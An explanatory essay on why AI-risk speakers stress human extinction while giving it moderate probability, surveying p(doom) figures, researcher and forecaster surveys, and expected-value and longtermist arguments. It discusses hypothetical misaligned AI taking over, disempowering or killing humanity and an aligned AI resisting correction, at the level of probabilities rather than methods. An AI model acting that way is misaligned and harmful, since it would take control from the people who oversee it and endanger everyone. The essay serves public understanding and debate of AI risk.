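# Emphasizing AI extinction scenarios while holding moderate credence in them

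## What does it mean to emphasize extinction while thinking it unlikely?

Many of the researchers, company founders, philosophers and campaigners who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity think that it probably will not. When they address the public, they often mention human extinction in the title or opening sentence. When asked for a probability, many say something like 10% or 20%. Critics find this combination misleading. Defenders reply that a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is the most important thing these people have to say, and that it would be strange to mention it only later.

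In the simplest case that critics object to, a speaker privately puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. The speaker opens a talk with "AI could kill every person on Earth", spends most of the hour on how that might happen, and closes by asking for new laws. The audience leaves thinking that the speaker expects everyone to die. Every sentence in the talk was true, since "could" is consistent with 10% as well as 90%. The critics object that the talk gave the audience a false belief about the speaker's view, which the speaker could have foreseen and did nothing to prevent.

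The practice drew wide attention in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the odds of this happening within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took the post for either a blunder or a marketing ploy.

### The terms

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. A moderate credence, roughly 1% to 50%, is too high to dismiss but too low for the person to expect the outcome. This range is wide, and the criticism of emphasizing extinction is much stronger against a speaker at 2% than against one at 45%. Emphasis means giving one outcome the title, the opening or most of the space in a message. Anyone can check a message for emphasis without knowing what its author believes, which is partly why emphasis and credence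 can so easily differ.

Extinction means the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The wider term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk* (2013) defines a risk as existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently ruin its potential for a desirable future. Under the second half of that definition, an existential catastrophe can leave billions of people alive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples that fall short of extinction, including a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Greaves also notes that under some ethical views early extinction would not be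 so very bad, but people who hold those views may still regard permanent tyranny as a catastrophe.

For AI, the main alternative to extinction is disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real say over their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints. It gives gradual disempowerment its own branch of the probability tree because it need not begin with a disaster. Usage outside such papers is looser. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, for example, uses "x-risk", short for existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI, and says so in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026).

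An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not people survive. People disagree about how often a takeover would end in extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned systems (ones that go egregiously against their developers' intentions) would kill about half of all living people in expectation, and would cause literal extinction about 25% of the time. He reasons that sparing humanity would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such systems would eventually control, so even a faint motive to do so might be enough. One reader replied that even a faint motive was no more than 10% to 15% likely, which would make extinction the usual result. This disagreement matters for anyone who emphasizes extinction, because a person who accepted Greenblatt's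 guess would put extinction by that route at only 25%, even if they were certain that a takeover was coming.

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause a catastrophe. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) calls the term suddenly mainstream and likens giving a p(doom) to making up a number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, is less dismissive but reports no standard method for arriving at the figure. People also disagree about what it measures. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists possible meanings, including the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die soon after human-level AI arrives, if it arrives.

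The confusion leads people to misunderstand each other's estimates. A commenter under King's essay imagines Alice, who puts doom at 90%, and Bob, who puts it at 5%. Alice means disempowerment and Bob means extinction, and they agree about the likelihood of both. Alice leaves thinking that Bob considers disempowerment unlikely, when he considers it nearly certain and is willing to accept it. Something similar happens in the press. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A year later, Axios cited that figure as an echo of Hubinger's position, although Hubinger was talking about human extinction within ten years and Amodei's phrase includes neither a specific outcome nor a date.

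### One person, several numbers

Take a researcher with three beliefs. It is 80% likely that somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by 2050. If somebody does, a takeover is 25% likely. If there is a takeover, it is 40% likely to end in extinction. What this researcher should say about the risk depends on what the questioner asks:

- If superintelligence arrives by 2050, how likely is a takeover? 25%.
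- How likely is it that superintelligence arrives by 2050 and a takeover follows? 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%.
- How likely is it that all this happens and everyone dies? 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 8%.

A journalist could report any of the three as the researcher's p(doom) without misquoting them, even though the largest is three times the smallest. The same beliefs also imply a 12% chance of a takeover that leaves survivors (0.80 × 0.25 × 0.60), so a researcher who gives a talk about extinction is emphasizing the less likely of the two takeover outcomes. Replacing the 40% with Greenblatt's 25% lowers the chance of extinction from 8% to 5%. These calculations also leave out other routes to extinction, such as a war or an engineered pandemic that AI makes possible, so the total chance that AI kills everyone would be somewhat higher.

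Economists have written the same structure down in general form. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, start with the probability *p*₁ that transformative AI arrives and the probability *p*₂ that it then takes over. They add the probability *p*₃ that the AI in charge is misaligned, and the probability *p*₄ that an aligned AI nevertheless resists correction. Their formula then simplifies to

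$$p(doom) = p_1 p_2 \left[1 - (1 - p_3)(1 - p_4)\right]$$

and the result means nothing until somebody fixes a time horizon. Takeover by an aligned and correctable AI counts as a good outcome in this model, which is not how most people use the word "takeover". Growiec and Prettner define doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and in the same sentence they describe both routes to it, through a misaligned AI and through an aligned one that resists correction, as paths to extinction. If the slip can happen next to the equation, it can certainly happen in an interview.

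The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has given two probabilities, neither of which is strictly a credence in extinction: 20% that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes both.

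Estimates also depend on what the speaker assumes other people will do. Christiano put the probability of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares object to single figures for this reason. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't, and the number doesn't show which.

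A person may have two credences in the same outcome, even when the date and assumptions are fixed. An independent impression is the credence they reach from the arguments alone, while an all-things-considered credence also gives weight to what other informed people think. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, gave both in 2024. He said he thought the risk of the existential threat was more than 50%, and added that a figure that accounted for the opinions of everybody he knew would be 10% to 20%. The page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website includes only the first half of the remark.

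It is useful to keep both, because if everyone reports only the blended figure, a few early opinions get counted repeatedly and a group can reach a false consensus. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *independent impression*, several writers arrived at the distinction separately. One of them, Gregory Lewis, called the two "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". In academic philosophy, *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a thinker who defers to the experts while her original conclusion still seems right to her, and argues that such leanings can make an inquiring group more accurate. For decisions, though, the usual advice is to act on the all-things-considered credence, which is also the most natural reading of "privately puts it at 10%" in the charge.

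### Loud and quiet warnings

A message is loud if it emphasizes extinction, and quiet if it omits extinction or keeps it in the background. Credence and loudness can combine in four ways.

| | Loud message | Quiet message |
|---|---|---|
| High credence (above 50%) | Expects extinction and leads with it | Expects extinction and leads with something else |
| Moderate credence (1% to 50%) | Thinks extinction unlikely and leads with it (the disputed case) | Thinks extinction unlikely and gives it little room |

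Yudkowsky and Soares belong at the top left. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, but readers are right to conclude that they expect extinction if superintelligence is built. Speakers at the top right face the opposite complaint about candor, because they tell the public less than they fear.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good example of the bottom right. The long report breaks the worry into six premises, gives each a rough credence, and arrives at about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith raised that estimate to more than 10% a year later. The title names the catastrophe, but as a question. The estimate appears in the abstract, and Carlsmith warns later in the report that it is highly unstable. The fifth premise concerns the permanent disempowerment of nearly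 all of humanity, and extinction is mentioned as one of several ways AI systems might bring that about.

The disputed case is at the bottom left, and some messages fit both boxes on the left. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories listed in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* include Dan Hendrycks, whose p(doom) was above 80%, and Yoshua Bengio, who put a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. The statement places the same emphasis on extinction whoever signs it, and a reader cannot tell from it what each signatory expects. Hinton also signed, and his place in the table depends on which of the two credences one uses.

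### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about the disputed case often stall because one side defends the choice of topic while the other attacks the impression it leaves.

Whether extinction deserves attention depends on how bad it would be, how likely it is and what anyone can do about it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would justify extreme alarm. Gowers, who is unsure how worried to be, points out that cutting the probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save over eight million lives in expectation. Greenblatt argues that people should act much the same whether a takeover would cause extinction 10% of the time or 90%. If all of this is right, there is a strong case for raising the subject, but that doesn't settle whether listeners come away with an accurate picture of what the speaker thinks.

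Only evidence about audiences can settle what they come to believe. Axios suggests that AI researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect" foreign to most people, in which 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Someone who hears "10%", believes 10% and is horrified has understood the speaker's view, so an audience's alarm is poor evidence that anyone has misled it. The critics need to show that people who hear a loud warning think the speaker's estimate is higher than it is.

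What a speaker owes the audience is an ethical question that facts about belief can't settle alone. A listener can form a false belief through no fault of the speaker, for instance by reading only a headline that an editor wrote, while a speaker who tries to leave a false impression does wrong even if nobody believes it. Speakers might owe their audience disclosure of their own credence in the outcome they warn about. King advises against this for general audiences, arguing that most people find explicit probabilities weird, and that attaching them to a claim that already sounds weird makes both easier to reject. King recommends saying "It's risky" and leaving the numbers to people who are used to them. This is advice about persuasion, and following it leaves listeners unable to tell whether the speaker's credence is 10% or 90%.

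A disclosed probability also has to refer to the outcome under discussion. If the researcher with the three beliefs ends a talk on extinction by offering "25%", a sincere estimate of the chance of takeover, the audience would reasonably take it as the chance that everyone dies, which the researcher puts at 8%.

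## How likely do the people who warn of extinction think it is?

Most people who warn of extinction give a probability between 10% and 50%, though many of those figures also include outcomes other than extinction. The closest thing to a census is a February 2026 survey of people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. One question read "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

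Roughly three-quarters of these people have a credence of 50% or less, and none thinks the danger is negligible. The nine who answered 70% or more expect a catastrophe, though not necessarily extinction.

The question doesn't mention AI, and one respondent explained that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. It also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents gave the two very different probabilities. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived, while a third wondered how much control most people have over their lives today. The 25% is therefore an upper limit on the median respondent's credence that AI will kill everyone this century, and that credence could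 be much lower.

The organizers invited people who already worked on these risks. One researcher objected that the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and that calling them the field's leaders gave more prominence to views that were already prominent. This is a good reason not to cite 25% as what experts believe. The objection matters less when estimating what people who warn of extinction believe, because nearly all of them are self-selected in the same way. But the summit's guests are not the same group as the people who warn publicly, and the survey may have missed some of the most outspoken campaigners.

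Two surveys of AI risk researchers in 2021 had already shown that estimates depend heavily on who is asked and how. In one, 44 people gave a median of 30% for the future turning out drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what their operators intended. In the other, 75 people gave a median of 10% for any existential catastrophe due to AI, even though this should be more likely because it also includes deliberate misuse. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, had a median of 70% and made up a larger share of the first group. But leaving them out, along with everyone who named no employer, lowers the first survey's median only to 26%. The answer format may explain some of the remaining difference, since the second survey offered fourteen choices below 10% and only two above 90%.

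### What named people have said

Public figures rarely give estimates as specific as the summit's question. Axios lists estimates from Hinton, Amodei and Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* adds one from Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who called his figure "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

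| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton (2024) | Over 50% on his own view, 10% to 20% after weighing others' | The "existential threat" | None |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Elon Musk (2024) | 10% to 20% | The end of humanity | None |
| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | Around 20% | A catastrophic outcome | None |
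| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | None |
| Geoffrey Irving (2026) | About 50% | Extinction | None |
| Marcus Williams (2026) | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) | No number, but "Everyone Dies" | Extinction | If anyone builds superintelligence |

Unlike Hubinger's, most of these figures lack a definite outcome, a date, or both. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* cautions against comparing such numbers directly. It instead groups the speakers by their reasons for worry, chiefly whether they think outside control of AI can work.

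The charge does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, but it is less clear whether it applies to Williams. Suppose he thought regulation or a slowdown was 40% likely and would remove the danger completely. His overall credence in extinction would then be 0.60 × 70% = 42%, so he would consider extinction less likely than not.

Axios cites only Hinton's lower figure, 10% to 20%, and describes it as the chance that AI causes human extinction. Anyone who hears only that figure will underestimate how worrying Hinton finds the arguments, which is the opposite of the critics' complaint. When Musk gave his estimate in 2024, he said he probably agreed with Hinton, so the table counts the lower figure more than once and its estimates are not all independent.

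### Christiano's breakdown

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, published one of the few sets of estimates that distinguish AI takeover from mass death and other failures. He defined powerful AI as AI capable of making human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Credence | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that those AIs go on to build |
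| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some outcomes twice. The last row is the broadest and the most natural one to call Christiano's p(doom). Of its 46 percentage points, 20 cover outcomes in which most people die. The other 26, more than half, cover outcomes in which humanity ruins its future but most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

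None of the rows gives the probability of extinction, because the death of most people can leave many survivors. If Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, Christiano's 22% for takeover would imply a roughly 5.5% chance that a takeover kills everyone, about an eighth of the headline figure. Christiano also cautioned that his numbers were imprecise and changed from day to day.

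By September 2026 Christiano's language had hardened, but it still concerned control more than extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Extinction appears in the headline but not in the quoted words. In a fuller statement that Axios printed as he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, but he said only that "most people could die" in that case.

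### AI researchers in general

Surveys of AI researchers cover a much wider group than the people who warn of extinction, but both sides cite them constantly. In the best-known survey, from October 2023, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts also asked everyone to assume that machines will exist that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called high-level machine intelligence, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The exact wordings and most of the results below come from the first version of the paper on the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future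 of AI* (2024).

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

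The median answer in the second row is twice that in the first, but the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. Every case in which humans lose control of AI and go extinct is also a case in which AI advances cause extinction. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit should have lowered the answers, but the median stayed the same.

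Several researchers complained about the survey's framing. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the questions after reading them. He objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, and that almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion.

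Dietterich's point about assumptions applies only to the fourth row of the table, since the three extinction questions have no such condition. Van Erven is right that those questions are vague, but vagueness didn't necessarily inflate the answers, since the one version that named a cause got the highest median. Dietterich's doubt that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis is the more damaging criticism.

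Frightened researchers may also have been more likely to reply, since only 15% of those contacted took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace answers that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of people who started the survey finished it. She also found that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the headline result, though it also means that many respondents had barely considered the subject.

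The figures are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Other recent surveys measure different things. For Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that existential threats were not the main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% could easily name misinformation instead. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a poll in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. People could support that at almost any credence, depending on what they think would be lost in a slowdown.

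Self-selected groups give much higher estimates. The organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the first question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (March 2026) reports that the median answer before the talks fell in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. It attributes the gap largely to self-selection, but also lists a change of wording, the use of bands, and two years of AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of the people who had signed up to predict AI progress gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% gave them at least a 10% chance.

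People can exaggerate a sound survey's results by describing them carelessly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* states that AI researchers estimate a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years. The number is correct, but the survey question also covered disempowerment, and the mean is nearly three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Speakers can also choose a larger or smaller figure from the same survey, since it produced several genuine ones.

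### Forecasters

Professional and amateur forecasters with strong records, known as superforecasters, give far lower figures. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, they and specialists in various risks debated one another and then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues summarize the results:

- Superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%.
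- AI experts gave 3%.
- Nuclear and biological risk experts gave 2%.
- People who study existential risk in general gave 4.75%.

There were only 15 people in the last group, and the range of uncertainty around their median runs from 1.9% to 14%.

The summit guests' 25% is some 65 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Part of that gap certainly reflects a real difference in worry, but the superforecasters in the tournament estimated the risk of extinction by AI, while the summit guests, more than three years later, estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment from any cause. In 2022, only about a fifth of the superforecasters thought that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2050.

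Participants in the tournament also thought extinction was much less likely than a smaller disaster in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median probability for the smaller disaster was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI specialists. For extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the superforecasters' median was more than five times lower and the specialists' was four times lower.

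A newer survey asked its expert panel only about a lesser disaster than extinction, an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert put the probability at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work. An expert who gives that catastrophe 10% can give at most 10% to extinction from AI by 2100. The question also leaves out a peaceful but permanent loss of control, which many of the people who warn of extinction consider a large part of the danger.

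### Would a takeover kill everyone?

How much the probability of extinction differs from that of takeover depends on what misaligned systems would do with people after taking control. In his 2025 estimate of the deaths from a takeover, Greenblatt separates two dangers. A struggle for control might kill many people, since humans could resist and an AI might find it easier to kill them than to outmaneuver them. An AI-run economy would then expand across the planet and could destroy the conditions survivors need to live. Greenblatt's argument that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources applies to the second danger. His 25% chance of extinction covers the three centuries after a takeover.

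Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such reprieve. In their view, training gives an AI strange goals that nobody chose, and an AI pursuing those goals at full scale would use up what humans need to survive. They doubt that slight concern for humans would help much, because an AI that cared a little about something like humans might settle for a substitute that no human would want. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether AI systems will care about people at all, and partly on whether a small amount of care would keep actual people alive.

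The answer greatly affects what a speaker should say about extinction. If the chance of takeover is 20%, Greenblatt's figure implies a 5% chance of extinction from takeover. The reader who gave at most a 15% chance that AI would have a faint motive to spare humanity would have to put extinction at 17% or more, assuming it follows whenever that motive is missing.

In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and said that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together those views imply a credence of about 9% in extinction through takeover, although the calculation is rough because Greenblatt's estimate covers a longer time span. Shlegeris could truthfully warn of a one-in-three chance of losing control of the world. If he emphasized extinction instead, he would be drawing attention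 to a much less likely event.

The summit survey asked whether people working on existential risk should move resources toward or away from various problems. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing humans from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents slightly favored spending less on takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about changes to current spending, so a respondent could think misaligned AI the greatest danger and still believe that it already gets enough attention. Even so, the answers suggest that extinction was not the respondents' only serious fear.

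Others fear extinction specifically. Like Hubinger, Nanda and Irving gave their figures for extinction, although they could have used broader terms. The 2023 joint statement is less specific. On the page for its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explains that it kept the text short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. The short text let people sign whether or not they thought a takeover would kill everyone.

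## Does a small chance of extinction deserve the most attention?

People usually defend emphasizing extinction, even when it is unlikely, by appealing to expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its value. An unlikely outcome can account for nearly all of the expected harm if it is bad enough.

Suppose the world's 8.3 billion people face two dangers. One is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone. The other is a 50% chance of a disaster that kills 10 million. One way to compare them is to multiply each probability by the number of deaths.

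| Danger | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 5% | 8.3 billion | 415 million |
| Smaller disaster | 50% | 10 million | 5 million |

Extinction is a tenth as likely as the smaller disaster, but it accounts for about 99% of the expected deaths. The two would have equal expected deaths only if the chance of extinction fell to about 0.06%. Even at the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, extinction accounts for about 32 million expected deaths, more than six times as many as the smaller disaster.

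The figure of 415 million "expected deaths" averages two outcomes in this example: a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a 95% chance that it kills nobody. The figure is only for comparing dangers and doesn't predict that 415 million people will die. A person can rely on it while saying plainly that extinction is unlikely.

### Counting future people

The table leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and most of human history might still be ahead.

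Bostrom put numbers on this idea in 2013. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ people could live lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives in expectation, or 100 million. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord added reasons based on the past, such as what the living owe to earlier generations for what they inherited. He estimated a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, based on a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does.

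Some longtermists (people who give great weight to the long-term future) think this argument proves too much. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that it would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would remove that government from office, and many of them don't accept the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed.

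The longtermist argument also does not single out extinction. Permanent disempowerment could destroy nearly as much of the future's value, even if billions of people survive it. A researcher who puts extinction at 8% and a takeover with survivors at 12% should, on this view, worry about the whole 20%. Some longtermists would widen the focus further. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", tells altruists to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule, which does not distinguish a mediocre future from a wonderful one.

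### Counting only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use the standard cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they get a 17% risk over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

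They then put a price on a package of precautions:

- The package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting that sum by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, comfortably more than the cost.

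About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. The calculation excludes the lives of foreigners. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic than 0.1.

This is a strong argument for preventing catastrophes, but only a small part of it concerns AI. Shulman and Thornley itemize roughly $320 billion in costs, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for pandemics. They defend the 0.1-point reduction, which covers the whole package, as a low bar rather than deriving it. If $646 billion is the right value for 0.1 points, the AI spending would be worth its cost if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. Its chance may well be higher, but the calculation doesn't show whether it is.

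A catastrophe that kills 5 billion people is more than half as deadly as extinction, so counting deaths doesn't justify focusing only on extinction either. Christiano put the chance that most humans die at 20%, while his figure for takeover implies a chance of extinction closer to 5%. Someone who shares those estimates and cares only about people alive today has more reason to emphasize mass death than extinction.

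Counting only the living can even favor taking the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and aging that kill most of them. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with it. If the only choice is to launch it immediately or never, then launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

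$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%. Bostrom likens the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

Almost nobody faces a choice between now and never, and Bostrom also models delays during which AI becomes safer. In his model, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, replied in *full speed ahead* that this is a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. They disagree about what to do, although Bostrom agrees that the risk is substantial. A listener can therefore accept what a speaker says about the chance of extinction and still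 reject the speaker's policy.

### What an extra unit of effort achieves

Working on an enormous danger can still be a poor use of the next dollar or hour, because the good it does depends on how much it changes the probability. Suppose one program lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.999%, and another with the same cost lowers the chance of the smaller disaster from 50% to 40%. The first saves 83,000 lives in expectation, and the second saves a million. The extinction program would have to cut the risk by about 0.012 percentage points, twelve times as much as it does, to save as many lives as the other.

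An April 2026 essay, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, illustrates this with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you still have no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. The essay concludes that a high p(doom) can't by itself justify working on AI safety, and that the person doing the work also needs a reasonable chance of making a difference.

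How much this matters depends on whom the speaker is addressing. One reader replied that arguments about AI risk are usually about what society or the US government should do, and a government can plausibly change the odds a great deal. A speaker who asks for new laws can rely on that, but one who urges a student to change careers needs to address what one more person could achieve. Another reader answered that many people's small contributions can add up to a large reduction in risk, and that it would be foolish for each of them to do nothing because their own share is tiny.

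This only works if the contributions actually reduce the risk, which is hard to know in advance. For example, safety research can help developers build more powerful systems, and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

Extra effort also achieves less as more people work on a problem, which may be why the summit's guests, on average, slightly favored spending less on misaligned AI. So a danger that accounts for 99% of expected deaths doesn't automatically deserve 99% of the money or of a speaker's time.

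### Is 5% a Pascalian probability?

Critics often compare the expected-value argument to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as a Christian even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite and what you give up is finite. In a modern variant called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Fanaticism is the philosophical term for the view that some tiny chance of a big enough prize is always better than a sure good.

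In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how ordinary reasoning can lead someone to stake everything on a tiny chance of an enormous reward. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks like a good deal because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. But after 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

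Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, like the person who accepts every trade, or timid, sometimes refusing an arbitrarily large gain because of a tiny increase in risk. Otherwise it must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

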